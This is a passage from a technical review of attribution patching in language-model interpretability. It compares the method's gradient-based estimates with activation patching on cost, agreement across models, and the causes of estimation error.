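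Syed and colleagues build a circuit by ranking the edges by absolute score and keeping the highest. *Beyond Patching* (2026) also derives component scores from edges, by adding the absolute scores of all edges that touch a component. Positive and negative scores can't cancel in this total, so it no longer estimates the component's patch effect.

### Other cheap scores

Several other scores take about as much compute as attribution patching, or less. Papers often use them for similar purposes, though not all of them estimate the effect of a patch.

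| Score | Calculation | What it measures | Does it estimate a patch effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | δ · gradient | Change in the metric if the component took its value from the other prompt | Yes |
| Gradient times activation | −activation · gradient, often as an absolute value | Change in the metric if the component's output were zero | Yes, for zero ablation |
| Weight-gradient norm | Length of the gradient with respect to the component's weights | Sensitivity of the metric to small changes in those weights | No |
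| Direct logit attribution | Output · unembedding direction | The component's own term in the logits | Only for the direct path to the output |

Gradient times activation is attribution patching with zero as the replacement, since δ is then $0 - a$. Gradient times activation is the older method and comes from pruning. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, wanted to remove feature maps (the channels of an image network) while increasing the training loss as little as possible. Testing each removal took too much computation, so they used the same first-order expansion and ranked the maps by $|a\cdot\nabla_a \mathcal{L}|$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss.

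Optimal Brain Damage, an earlier pruning method, dropped the first-order term because the gradient of the loss averages about zero after training. Molchanov and colleagues point out that this term still varies from example to example. If it is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, its average absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about $0.8\sigma$. Their score therefore reflects how much the effect of removing a feature map varies between examples, so a feature map can score high even if removing it would hardly change the average loss.

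Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, applied the score to attention heads. They multiplied each head's output by a mask variable that is normally 1 and removes the head when set to 0. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to the mask is the dot product of the head's output and the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. A head's score is the absolute value of this derivative, averaged over the data. By removing the lowest-scoring heads first, they could prune about 20% of the heads in a translation model and 40% of those in BERT without a noticeable loss of performance.

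Pruning heads in this order also gave better models than pruning them by the measured effect of removing each one alone. This is only weak evidence that the estimate is better than the measurement, because the measured effects were changes in translation quality or accuracy while the score used the loss. The effect of removing one head is also a poor guide to the effect of removing many together. Both pruning papers rescale the scores within each layer, so the results are no longer estimates in units of loss that can be compared across layers. The head score is still used, for instance in *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026), which tracks it during training.

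Gradient times activation needs no corrupted prompt. Nanda applies it to attention weights, multiplying each weight by its gradient to see which connections between positions matter on a single text. But without a corrupted prompt there is no controlled comparison, so on an IOI sentence, heads that only help the model predict that some name comes next also score high. The score also shares the weakness of zero ablation, whose effect on IOI comes largely from zero being a misleading value.

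The norm of the weight gradient measures something different from the patch effect. If a weight matrix $W$ multiplies an input $x$, and $g$ is the gradient at the output, then the gradient with respect to $W$ at one position is $g x^{\top}$, and its norm is $\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert$. This expression does not include δ, so the norm can be large even for a head whose output is identical on both prompts and whose patch effect is therefore zero.

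This sensitivity is useful for finding weights to change. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) uses weight gradients to look for where a 125-million-parameter model stores memorized text, and singles out the value matrix of one head in layer 1. Sensitivity is less convincing as a measure of importance. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) prunes heads by the product of their query, key and value gradient norms, but *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) compares the norms with the effects of mean ablation in small models and finds a systematic mismatch. On a sorting task, the average norms in the four layers were 0.139, 0.172, 0.093 and 0.052. Heads with a high norm and little causal importance were concentrated in layer 1, and heads with a low norm and high causal importance in layer 3.

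Direct logit attribution needs no gradient at all. It takes the component's term in the logits and projects it onto the direction that separates the two answers. For a component with output $c$ at the last position,

$$\text{DLA}(c) = \frac{(w_{\text{Mary}} - w_{\text{John}})\cdot c}{s}$$

Here $w$ is a token's unembedding vector and $s$ is the final LayerNorm's divisor, held fixed. The other steps of LayerNorm can be folded into the unembedding. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) further splits each head's term into contributions from earlier positions to compare the influence of different parts of a prompt.

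Nanda notes that the difference in this quantity between the clean and corrupted prompts is the result of patching only the path from the component to the logits. In the example with A and B, the differences are 1 and 2, which do add up to the full change of 3 because each route enters the sum only at its last step. On a single prompt, direct logit attribution amounts to zero ablation along the same path. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) shows that for other replacement values, the direct effect differs only by what the replacement contributes to the logits.

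An S-inhibition head, which works by changing what the name movers attend to, can therefore have a large patch effect and almost no direct logit attribution. The gap also appears outside IOI. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) compares direct and total effects for the Chinchilla components with the largest direct effects, and finds that the two effects correspond only loosely.

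Two other methods keep the general form of the backward score but replace the plain gradient. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points, and layer-wise relevance propagation uses different rules for the backward pass.

### Generating hypotheses

Nanda presents attribution patching as an exploratory technique for narrowing down which components to study. The researcher then checks the highest-scoring components with activation patching or a stricter test. False negatives are worse than false positives at this stage, because a false positive leads to one unnecessary patch, while an important component that scores near zero is never checked.

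Nanda argues that the linear estimate mostly fails where patching one component at a time also fails. For example, a name mover combines information about which name is repeated with information about where the names are. If the corrupted prompt is an unrelated text that lacks both, supplying either one alone has little effect, so activation patching will also miss the contribution of each. A better prompt pair or a joint patch can address this. Nanda's argument doesn't apply to components with large measured effects but tiny gradients, which are the most important false negatives.

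Current studies often follow the same two stages. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) asked whether tasks that share a network in the human brain also share neurons in a language model. They used attribution patching to score every MLP neuron in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. The two prompts in each pair differ in one detail that changes the answer, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". A neuron scores high only if its activation differs between the two prompts and the metric is sensitive to that difference.

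For each task, Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons. On average, tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons, and tasks in different domains shared 3.0%. Because the scores are only linear estimates, they then replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with their values from the alternative prompts and tested the model on the other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in different domains.

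This is good evidence that the selected neurons matter as a group, but it doesn't validate individual scores, because the ablation changed all the selected neurons at once. It also provides little evidence about false negatives, since Han and colleagues didn't replace the activations of most low-scoring neurons.

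## How much computation does each approach need?

Attribution patching takes the same few passes through a model no matter how many components it scores, so Han and colleagues could score every MLP neuron in models of up to 123 billion parameters.

### Counting the passes

Activation patching takes $N+2$ forward passes to measure the patch effects of $N$ components on one prompt pair, one for each prompt and one for each component. The total grows in proportion to the number of prompt pairs. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses attribution patching for this reason. Activation patching also takes a full extra pass for every layer and position in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), which studies a newer kind of model that controls robots.

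Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda counts a backward pass as two forward passes, which makes the total equivalent to about four forward passes. The factor of two comes from training, where the backward pass through a matrix multiplication computes two products of similar size, one for the gradient of the input and one for the gradient of the weights. Attribution patching doesn't need the weight gradients, so software that skips them can bring the total closer to three. Multiplying the gradients by the activation differences adds almost no computation. Corrected versions of the estimate need more computation. For example, Zhang and Wang's method adds one backward pass.

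Nanda works out the saving for GPT-2 XL on a prompt of 100 tokens. Patching each of its 1,200 heads at each position takes 120,000 runs, against the equivalent of four, so attribution patching is about 30,000 times cheaper. More generally, a model with $L$ layers, a stream of width $d$ and heads of 64 dimensions has $Ld/64$ heads. On a prompt of $P$ tokens the saving is therefore

$$\frac{(Ld/64)\,P}{4} = \frac{LdP}{256}$$

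The number of forward passes that patching needs grows with the model's depth and width and the prompt's length. It is about 500 for GPT-2 small on the fourteen-token IOI sentence, but 7.7 million for single neurons in GPT-2 XL.

Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron-and-position pairs in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt. Patching each pair separately would mean running about 2.8 trillion tokens through the model. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, but training also requires a backward pass, which brings the computation per token to about three times that of a forward pass alone. Patching every pair for a single prompt pair would therefore take roughly two thirds as much computation as training the model.

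Measured times show a similar gap for edges. *Query Circuits* (2025) compares edge attribution patching with ACDC, an algorithm that patches a model's edges one at a time and removes those with little effect. On one IOI prompt in GPT-2 Large, ACDC took about five hours on an A100 GPU, while edge attribution patching took less than ten seconds.

After the passes, edge scores still need a dot product for every pair of components in different layers, at every position, so the computation for this step grows with the square of the number of components. Kramár and colleagues calculate that in Pythia 2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the dot products take more computation than preparing the vectors that go into them, even when each MLP layer is treated as one component. If each neuron is a component, storage becomes a problem too. In a model with four times as many neurons per layer as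 stream dimensions, the neuron-to-neuron scores would take up $L-1$ times as much space as the MLP weights.

### When the saving shrinks

The 30,000-fold figure compares attribution patching with the most laborious way to patch. Nanda calls the comparison "somewhat unfair" because a researcher can start with coarse components and split only the important ones. In GPT-2 XL, one could patch each of the 1,200 heads at all positions at once, then patch the top 20 separately at each of the 100 positions. This takes 3,200 runs instead of 120,000, but the first round can miss a head whose positive effect at one position cancels its negative effect at another.

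Backward attribution saves little computation when a study needs only coarse scores. Patching all 24 attention and MLP layers of GPT-2 small takes 26 passes, which a modern GPT-2 setup finishes in seconds. Kramár and colleagues say that their speedups offer no benefit for large components on short prompts. Patching only some kinds of component also reduces computation. *Failure by Interference* describes patching only attention heads and keeping every MLP layer in the circuit for this reason, after edge attribution patching failed to give circuits with reasonable faithfulness.

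Some ways to reduce the computation for forward patching don't change the measurements. A patched run is identical to the unpatched one before the patched layer, so the software can save the residual stream and restart from there. If the patches are spread evenly over the layers, this avoids about half of the work. A patch also doesn't affect earlier positions, so the run can reuse their saved activations. If the patches are spread evenly over positions as well, the computation falls to roughly a quarter. In GPT-2 XL, that would still leave the equivalent of about 30,000 full runs, or 7,500 times the computation needed for attribution patching. The saving is larger when the two prompts first differ at a late position. For the IOI pair, every score at the first nine positions is zero, so only 720 of the 2,016 head-and-position pairs need a run.

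A GPU can process many copies of a prompt in one batch, each with a different patch. Batching doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic, but a single short prompt leaves most of a GPU idle, so a batched sweep can finish much sooner than one that runs the patches one at a time.

### Memory and missing gradients

A forward pass can discard each layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them, but a backward pass needs them again, so the software has to keep them. Attribution patching also needs the activations from the other prompt to compute δ.

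For GPT-2 XL on 100 tokens, one copy of the neuron activations is 30.7 million numbers, or about 120 megabytes in 32-bit precision. For Chinchilla on 1,024 tokens, one copy takes 5.4 gigabytes in 16-bit precision. This is small compared with the model's 140 gigabytes of weights, but the activations are only one of several quantities to store, and their size grows with the number of prompts in a batch. If the software stores attention weights, the memory they take grows with the square of the prompt length. Gradient checkpointing, a standard way to reduce memory use, keeps only a few results per layer and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. This adds about one forward pass, so attribution patching then takes five passes instead of four.

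Gradients can also be awkward to compute. Many large models run with quantized weights, which are stored in fewer bits. Fast low-precision code often supports only forward passes, although a layer with rounded weights is still an ordinary function of its input and can in principle be differentiated. Rounding the activations causes a more basic problem. A rounding function is flat except where it jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and the software has to compute gradients as if the activations weren't rounded.

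Sampled text causes a similar difficulty. If the metric is whether a model's written solution to a maths problem ends in the right answer, a small change to an activation usually leaves the text unchanged but occasionally switches a word, so there is no useful gradient. A researcher can use the log probability of a fixed answer instead, but that measures a different behaviour from solving the problem. Forward interventions work with any metric, but with this one each measurement requires generating a whole solution.

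### Making a forward sweep cheaper

Running the model in lower precision is one way to speed up forward patching. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *PAHQ*, using ACDC on IOI in GPT-2 small. They measured how well the results separated the edges of a known circuit from other edges, using the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. Ordinary ACDC scored 0.98, but it scored only 0.53 with everything rounded to 8 bits.

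Patching measures small differences, which 8-bit precision can lose. Some are smaller than the smallest step an 8-bit number can represent, so they become zero. Others disappear when the model adds them to a much larger number in the residual stream. Wang, Yang and colleagues therefore keep the head under test in 32-bit precision, run the other heads in 8 bits, and use a 16-bit format outside attention. The score recovers to 0.96, the running time falls from 99 minutes to 21, and memory use falls from 6.2 to 4.2 gigabytes.

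Much of the speedup comes from loading the next head's 32-bit weights onto the GPU while it is still computing. Without this overlap, the same method took 94 minutes. The method helps attribution patching less, since attribution patching scores all the components at once and would need high precision for all of them.

Another option is to test fewer components. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) discards heads before path patching, using a pruning score that takes little computation. Part of the score multiplies the size of a head's weights by the difference between its activations on the two prompts, which requires no gradient. This filter removed 56% of the heads on average. Because path patching tests pairs of heads, computation fell by more than that, by a factor of about 2.5 to 15.

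The filter also discards some important heads. The faster method found 86% of the heads that full path patching selected on IOI in GPT-2 small, but only 48% in GPT-2 Large. The pruning score doesn't account for how sensitive the metric is to each head's output. The gradient measures this sensitivity, so there is good reason to prefer attribution patching as a filter where gradients are available.

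### Patching many components at once

Kramár and colleagues tested three shortcuts that patch groups of components. All three assume that the effect of patching a group is roughly the sum of its members' individual effects.

The first uses random subsets. Each run includes every component with a small probability $p$ and patches all the included ones together. If $S^+$ is the collection of subsets that contain component $n$, and $S^-$ the collection of those that don't, the estimate is the difference between their average effects:

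$$\hat I(n) = \frac{1}{|S^+|}\sum_{\eta\in S^+} I(\eta) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S^-|}\sum_{\eta\in S^-} I(\eta)$$

The effects of the other components cancel on average, because each of those components is equally likely to be in either collection. Every run provides information about every component.

If components interact in pairs, the estimate for $n$ is off by $p$ times the sum of its interactions with the others. Suppose that noising either of two heads alone does nothing, but noising both lowers the logit difference by 3. With $p = 0.03$, the estimate for each head averages −0.09 instead of 0. Kramár and colleagues set $p$ to 0.01 and 0.03, after finding that larger values did worse.

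Random noise is a bigger obstacle. If effects add exactly, the standard error after $m$ runs on one prompt pair is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{n'\neq n} I(n')^2}$$

A component that accounts for 1% of the summed squared effects needs about 900 runs before its estimate is three standard errors from zero. This number doesn't depend on how many components the model has, so the method suits models in which a few components account for most of that sum. Components with small effects need far more runs to detect.

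The second shortcut divides the components into fixed blocks of size $B$ and patches each block as a unit, then patches the members of the blocks with the strongest effects one by one. Searching $b$ blocks this way takes $N/B + bB$ runs in total, which is lowest when $B = \sqrt{N/b}$. The third shortcut, hierarchical search, nests blocks inside larger blocks and always splits the most promising block next. If a single component has all the effect and each block splits into three, finding it takes about $3\log_3 N$ runs, or about 60 for the 2.7 billion neuron-and-position pairs in Chinchilla.

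With both kinds of block, two components with effects of 1 and −1 cancel if they are in the same block, so the search may never test them separately. Random subsets mostly avoid this problem.

The table shows how many forward passes each method needs for one prompt pair. We assume 1,000 random subsets. For the two block methods, we assume that ten components, each in a different block, produce the entire effect, and we leave out the two initial runs.

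| Method | Formula | 144 heads (GPT-2 small) | 120,000 heads × positions (GPT-2 XL) | 2.7 billion neurons × positions (Chinchilla) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | $N + 2$ | 146 | 120,002 | 2.7 billion |
| Attribution patching | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Random subsets | $m + 2$ | 1,002 | 1,002 | 1,002 |
| Fixed blocks, best size | $2\sqrt{bN}$ | 76 | 2,190 | 330,000 |
| Hierarchical search | at most about $3b\log_3 N$ | 150 | 330 | 600 |

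The last two rows are best cases. In a real model, thousands of components have small effects, and the total for a block of a hundred million neurons includes so many of these effects that it is probably a poor guide to whether the block contains an important neuron. Patching so much of the model at once also makes the assumption that effects add less likely to hold.

Kramár and colleagues compared the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. For each method, they counted the forward passes needed to compute the estimates and then patch components in ranked order until they had confirmed those with the largest true effects. All the shortcuts needed fewer passes than patching components in an arbitrary order, and attribution patching needed clearly fewer than the shortcuts. It was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated texts, which is a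 hard case because the method relies on small changes.

These tests covered only neurons and parts of attention heads at single positions. Kramár and colleagues are less sure that the linear estimate works for whole layers, and they suggest ordinary patching for those. If a long prompt makes that too slow, they recommend patching fixed blocks for a single prompt pair and random subsets for many pairs. Each random subset can use a different prompt pair, so unlike with the other methods, the number of runs doesn't have to grow with the number of pairs.

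Random subsets also work without gradients. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) used random subsets to look for the heads that Llama 3.1 8B needs for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They set random groups of heads to zero, measured the accuracy of the model's answers, and fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that sets most heads' estimated effects to exactly zero. In theory, if only $k$ of $N$ heads matter and their effects add, a number of measurements proportional to $k\log(N/k)$ is enough to find them.

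In one comparison, removing the five heads that this method selected after 100 evaluations lowered accuracy by 48.4 percentage points. Removing the top five from individual tests of all 1,024 heads lowered it by 47.9 points. The rankings themselves agreed much less closely. With 100 evaluations, the method found on average half of the top two heads from the individual tests and a third of the top five. With 300 evaluations, it found two thirds of the top two and just over half of the top five. Bair and colleagues explain that two heads cause most of the drop, so the order of the rest is mostly noise.

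Additivity also fails badly for some heads in this model. Removing head 1.29 alone lowered accuracy on maths tasks by 81.3 points. Removing any subset that includes it leaves almost no accuracy for the other heads to affect, so that run provides very little information about them.

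## How closely do backward scores match patching results?

Reported correlations between backward scores and patch effects range from 0.98 to almost zero. Some of this spread comes from real differences between models and components, and some comes from how each study measured agreement.

### Measures of agreement

Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs of scores and effects lie to a straight line, and it equals 1 when they lie exactly on a rising line. Spearman's rank correlation is the same measure computed on ranks instead of values. Top-$k$ recall is the share of the $k$ components with the largest patch effects that also rank in the top $k$ by backward score. Relative error is the gap between score and effect, divided by the size of the effect. It means little when the effect is close to zero, so it makes sense to compute it only for top components. Zhang and Wang, for instance,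 report it for the top five.

These measures can disagree completely, because a few components usually have most of the effect. Imagine 1,000 components, one with a patch effect of 3 and the rest with small random effects (a standard deviation of 0.02 around zero). Three possible sets of backward scores would give these results:

| Backward scores | Pearson | Spearman | Top-1 recall | Relative error of the top component |
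|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact for the large component, unrelated small values for the rest | 0.96 | about 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Zero for the large component, exact for the rest | 0.21 | above 0.99 | 0% | 100% |
| Twice the patch effect for every component | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Pearson correlation depends on squared deviations, so a single large component can push it close to 1 even if every other score is noise. Rank correlation weights all components equally, so a false negative barely lowers it, even when the missed component is the only one that matters. Neither correlation changes when all scores are too large by the same factor, but relative error does.

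In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) used attribution patching to find the heads that language models rely on to complete abstract patterns, such as AAABAAA followed by B. They first checked it against activation patching on the 5,120 heads of Llama-3.1-70B. The two methods' scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.983 but a rank correlation of only 0.60. The methods shared 95% of their top 20 heads, 90% of their top 50 and 91% of their top 150. This agreement is very good for making a shortlist, but they warn that the complete rankings are not interchangeable.

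With few components, one extreme value can create most of a correlation. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models (models that grade the answers of other models), includes a comparison of component scores with patch effects across 64 attention and MLP layers. In one case, the Pearson correlation was 0.42 (p = 0.0005), while the rank correlation was 0.125 (p = 0.33). The scores were projections onto the reward direction, similar to direct logit attribution, so the result is a reason for caution about correlation measures, not evidence about gradient estimates.

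### The first comparisons

Nanda made the original comparison on IOI in GPT-2 small, using scatter plots rather than correlation coefficients. The backward scores were close to the patch effects for head outputs, queries, keys, values and attention patterns, and for the outputs of whole attention and MLP layers, except the first MLP layer. Results for heads looked much the same whether or not each position had its own score. The scores were good enough to recover the broad outline of the IOI circuit.

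Backward scores matched patching results poorly for the first MLP layer and the residual stream. Nanda expected the residual stream to be a hard case because patching it is a large change. The residual stream scores still roughly showed how information moves from the repeated name to the end of the sentence.

Kramár and colleagues also plotted each component's true rank against its estimated rank in Pythia models. One plot shows results for the 12-billion-parameter model on the factual prompt "City: Barcelona, Country:", with Beijing as the alternative. Many attention components had large true effects but low estimated ranks, and a large share of these false negatives were queries and keys. Only a few MLP neurons stood out as false negatives.

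Attribution patching did only somewhat worse when the two prompts were unrelated texts. It also did well on two larger sets of prompts, one with 120 IOI pairs and one where the model must choose between "a" and "an".

These experiments used the log probability of the right token as the metric. It is not linear in the logits, so it is probably harder to estimate than a logit difference, and the good results are therefore not due to an easy metric. However, Kramár and colleagues scored each neuron after its nonlinear function, which makes the metric closer to linear in the activation. Scores for the same neurons before that function might agree less well with patching.

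They also looked only at ranks, so they present no evidence on whether the sizes of the estimates are right. They did not count false positives, because their procedure removes them with a later exact patch. Their results are good support for using attribution patching to choose which components to patch, but much weaker support for using the scores without patching anything afterwards.

### Eight models on one task

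*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) reports correlation coefficients for eight models. It tests a corrected method and measures standard attribution patching as the baseline.

They built 100 IOI prompt pairs from three sentence templates, such as "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]". The second prompt of each pair swaps the subject and the indirect object and keeps every other token. The metric is the logit difference. In each model they patched the residual stream, the attention outputs (apparently of whole layers, not single heads) and the MLP outputs, and computed backward scores for the same activations. They summed the scores over the hidden dimensions, which gives the dot product of δ and the gradient, and calculated the Pearson correlation between these sums and the measured patching effects.

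| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.753 | 0.979 | 0.195 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.671 | 0.961 | 0.551 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.740 | 0.461 | 0.006 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.728 | 0.981 | 0.507 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.695 | 0.879 | 0.501 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.684 | 0.933 | 0.717 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.230 | 0.395 | 0.471 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.391 | 0.942 | 0.910 |

Nanda found good estimates for every MLP layer but the first. This is compatible with the low correlation of 0.195 for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Small if the first layer's error is large enough to dominate the correlation, as in the second row of the imaginary example. The plots by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues for GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-410M also suggest that the estimates are unreliable for the first MLP layer.

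The same could be true of the 0.006 for GPT-2 Large. A Pearson correlation near zero can come from errors in every MLP layer or from a huge error in one, so it doesn't show that backward scores for MLP layers in that model are worthless. The difference matters a lot to a researcher, who could correct a single bad score by patching that layer, which takes very little computation. A rank correlation or a recall figure next to each number would have helped to tell the two cases apart.

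### Size, architecture or component type?

Component type explains part of the pattern. The median correlation is 0.94 for attention outputs, 0.69 for the residual stream and 0.50 for MLP outputs, and attention outputs have the highest correlation in six of the eight models. The exceptions are large, though, and in GPT-2 Large the correlation is 0.740 for the residual stream but 0.461 for attention outputs.

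For attention outputs, agreement tends to fall as models grow. It falls within all three families that have more than one model, and ranking the eight models by size and by agreement gives a rank correlation of −0.83. Gemma2-2B is an exception, reaching 0.942 even though it is more than three times as large as GPT-2 Large. MLP outputs show no such trend, since agreement is higher for GPT-2 Medium than for both the smaller and the larger GPT-2 model.

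The result from Llama-3.1-70B is further evidence that size alone doesn't explain the low correlation in Qwen2-7B. Llama-3.1-70B is about ten times as large, but its correlation is 0.983 instead of 0.395. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Pinier and colleagues scored single heads on a different task and patched in a head's average clean output instead of its output on a matched prompt. Whole attention layers could get harder to estimate in larger models even if single heads do not. But the result shows that attribution patching doesn't stop working in general above a few billion parameters.

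How closely the scores match may also depend on architecture. The MLPs in Qwen2 and Gemma 2 are gated, meaning they multiply two transformed copies of their input together, while those in GPT-2 and Pythia are not. Of the three component types, MLP outputs have the lowest correlation in all five ungated models, and the residual stream has the lowest in all three gated models. I wouldn't put much weight on this, because the gated models are also newer and differ from the others in their normalization and training data, and eight models from four families are too few to separate these causes.

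*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* compares both kinds of patching on two robot-control models and holds more things constant. It applies them to the residual stream of the module that generates a robot's movements. Both models get the same camera images and the same altered instructions, for example with "left" changed to "right", and both use the same kind of prediction error as the metric. The Pearson correlation between the two kinds of patching scores was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 for π0.5.

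Component type can't explain this difference, because both figures are for the residual stream. Size is also unlikely to explain it, since the module in π0.5 has only 300 million parameters. One architectural difference is that GR00T N1.7 brings in the instruction through dedicated attention layers, while π0.5 shares its attention with the language model it is built on. The models also differ in other ways, so the cause is still unknown.

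None of these three properties predicts agreement well enough to rely on, so researchers have to measure agreement on each new model, at least for a sample of components.

### A check on 1,600 heads

A low correlation can also come from a bug in the software. In *Characterize Then Distill*, Saha Roy (2026) studied how Qwen3-14B, a model with 40 layers of 40 heads each, chooses diagnosis codes for hospital discharge summaries. The prompt lists 5,651 possible codes, and the model writes each code one character at a time, so every choice is made at a single token.

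Saha Roy compared the two methods at ten places in one document where the model picks the first letter of a code. To measure a head's exact effect at each place, Saha Roy replaced the head's output with its mean over the document and recorded how much the model's preference for its chosen letter changed. Doing this for every head took 16,000 patches. The backward score used the same mean as the replacement.

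The code that collected the gradients mistakenly detached each layer's head outputs from the computation graph, the record that the software follows backward to apply the chain rule. The gradient therefore could not pass through later attention layers, so the scores left out each head's effects through the queries, keys or values of later heads. Saha Roy fixed the code and repeated the comparison.

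| Agreement with exact effects | Gradient path cut | Gradient path intact |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation, all heads | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Pearson correlation, heads with effects above the noise | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Effect of the top 20 by score, as a share of the effect of the true top 20 | 48% | 92% |

With the path intact, the 20 highest-scoring heads included 16 of the true top 20.

The defect caused no error message, and Saha Roy noticed it only because a later analysis returned zeros at every position except the last. A result of 0.36 is believable for a linear approximation in a 14-billion-parameter model, and it is close to the 0.395 for attention outputs in Qwen2-7B. Nothing suggests that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues made a similar mistake, but the example shows how easily one could attribute a bug's effect to the model's nonlinearity.

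A more direct test is to patch in only a small fraction of δ. The linear estimate has to be right for a small enough step, so any remaining mismatch with the measured effect points to a bug in the code or to rounding error. This test would miss a fault like Huang's misplaced hook, described earlier, because the patch and the gradient could both be in the same wrong place.

How much the cut matters depends on the decision. For 1,959 choices between two similar codes, Saha Roy patched 56 preselected heads exactly, and the median correlation between the patching results and the faulty scores was 0.72. More of those heads' effect probably bypasses later attention layers. The heads were also selected differently, so the 0.72 isn't directly comparable with the 0.36.

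Even with the intact path, the rank correlation over all 1,600 heads was only 0.51, and noise in the exact measurements may explain much of the shortfall. Across six identical runs, the model's preferences varied with a standard deviation of 0.046 nats, because some GPU computations do not give exactly the same result each time. Saha Roy treats effects below about 0.14 nats as indistinguishable from zero. Between 71 and 397 heads exceeded that level at each decision, so at least three quarters of the heads had no measurable effect. The order of those heads is mostly random, so no estimate could match it. The rank correlation of 0.60 in Llama-3.1-70B may have a similar explanation, though Pinier and colleagues do not report a noise level.

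### Which findings rest on IOI alone?

Backward scores also found most of the strongest individual attention heads outside IOI, in pattern completion and medical coding, with different models, metrics and replacement values. These checks make it unlikely that the good results for heads are specific to one sentence template. But each covers only one model, and the medical one covers only one document, so they don't establish how often the method fails. The weaker results for queries and keys come from both IOI and a factual prompt.

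The evidence on whole MLP layers is much narrower. Nanda and Rezaei Jafari et al. both used IOI, which depends mostly on attention heads. Factual recall would be a better test because it appears to depend more on early MLP layers, but Kramár et al. scored only single neurons there. Estimates that are good for neurons may not be good for the layer, because patching a whole layer is a much larger change. The apparent decline with size for attention outputs is also based on IOI, with only three templates.

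The robot models add a second task to the residual stream comparison. Backward scores match patching results more closely in one robot model than in any of the eight language models, and less closely in the other than in any of the eight. The range of 0.23 to 0.75 found on IOI is therefore a poor guide to how closely they will match in a new model.

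## Why does the backward estimate miss the effect of some patches?

An attribution patching score is exact if the slope of the metric stays the same from $a$ to $a+\delta$, so every numerical error comes from a change in that slope. In a transformer, the slope changes because of the softmax, the MLP's nonlinear function, LayerNorm, and any multiplication of two activations. A small error from any of these can become large when a component affects the output in two opposite ways.

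### Saturation

Suppose the metric is $10\cdot\text{sigmoid}(a)$, where $\text{sigmoid}(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A patch lowers $a$ from 6 to −2. The metric falls from 9.98 to 1.19, so the true effect is −8.78. The slope at $a = 6$ is only 0.025, and multiplying it by δ = −8 gives a score of −0.20. The score misses most of the effect because it uses only the slope at the starting point, where the curve is nearly flat.

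The reverse patch, from −2 to 6, has a true effect of +8.78. The slope at −2 is 1.05, so the backward score is 8.40, which is nearly right. This is partly luck, because the slope rises to 2.5 at $a = 0$ and then falls almost to zero, but its average over the path is about 1.1, close to the slope at −2. Noising and denoising would have effects of the same size here, but one backward score would be more than forty times the other. Direction also matters in real models. On IOI in Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues found that their improved version of attribution patching did noticeably worse for denoising than for noising, and they have no satisfactory explanation.

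Attention weights follow the same curve. Call the dot product of a query and a key an attention score. If a patch changes one key, then for any given query it changes only one score, $s$. Let $R$ be the sum of the exponentials of the other scores. The weight on that key's position is

$$p = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+R} = \text{sigmoid}(s - \ln R)$$

The example above is therefore like a head that puts 99.8% of its attention on one token before the patch and 12% after it. The slope of the attention weight $p$ with respect to the score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the weight is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when the weight is 0.01 or 0.99.

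A patched query changes all the scores at once. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, derive the slope of the output with respect to each score. With $g_k$ for the derivative of the metric with respect to the weight on position $k$, it is

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial s_j} = p_j\sum_{k\neq j} p_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

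This is close to zero when $p_j$ is near 0, and also when $p_j$ is near 1, because all the other weights are then near 0. It is also close to zero when the positions that receive attention all have similar $g$, for instance because they hold the same information. In that case, changing a single score in an exact patch also has little effect, so the small value is due to redundancy, not numerical error.

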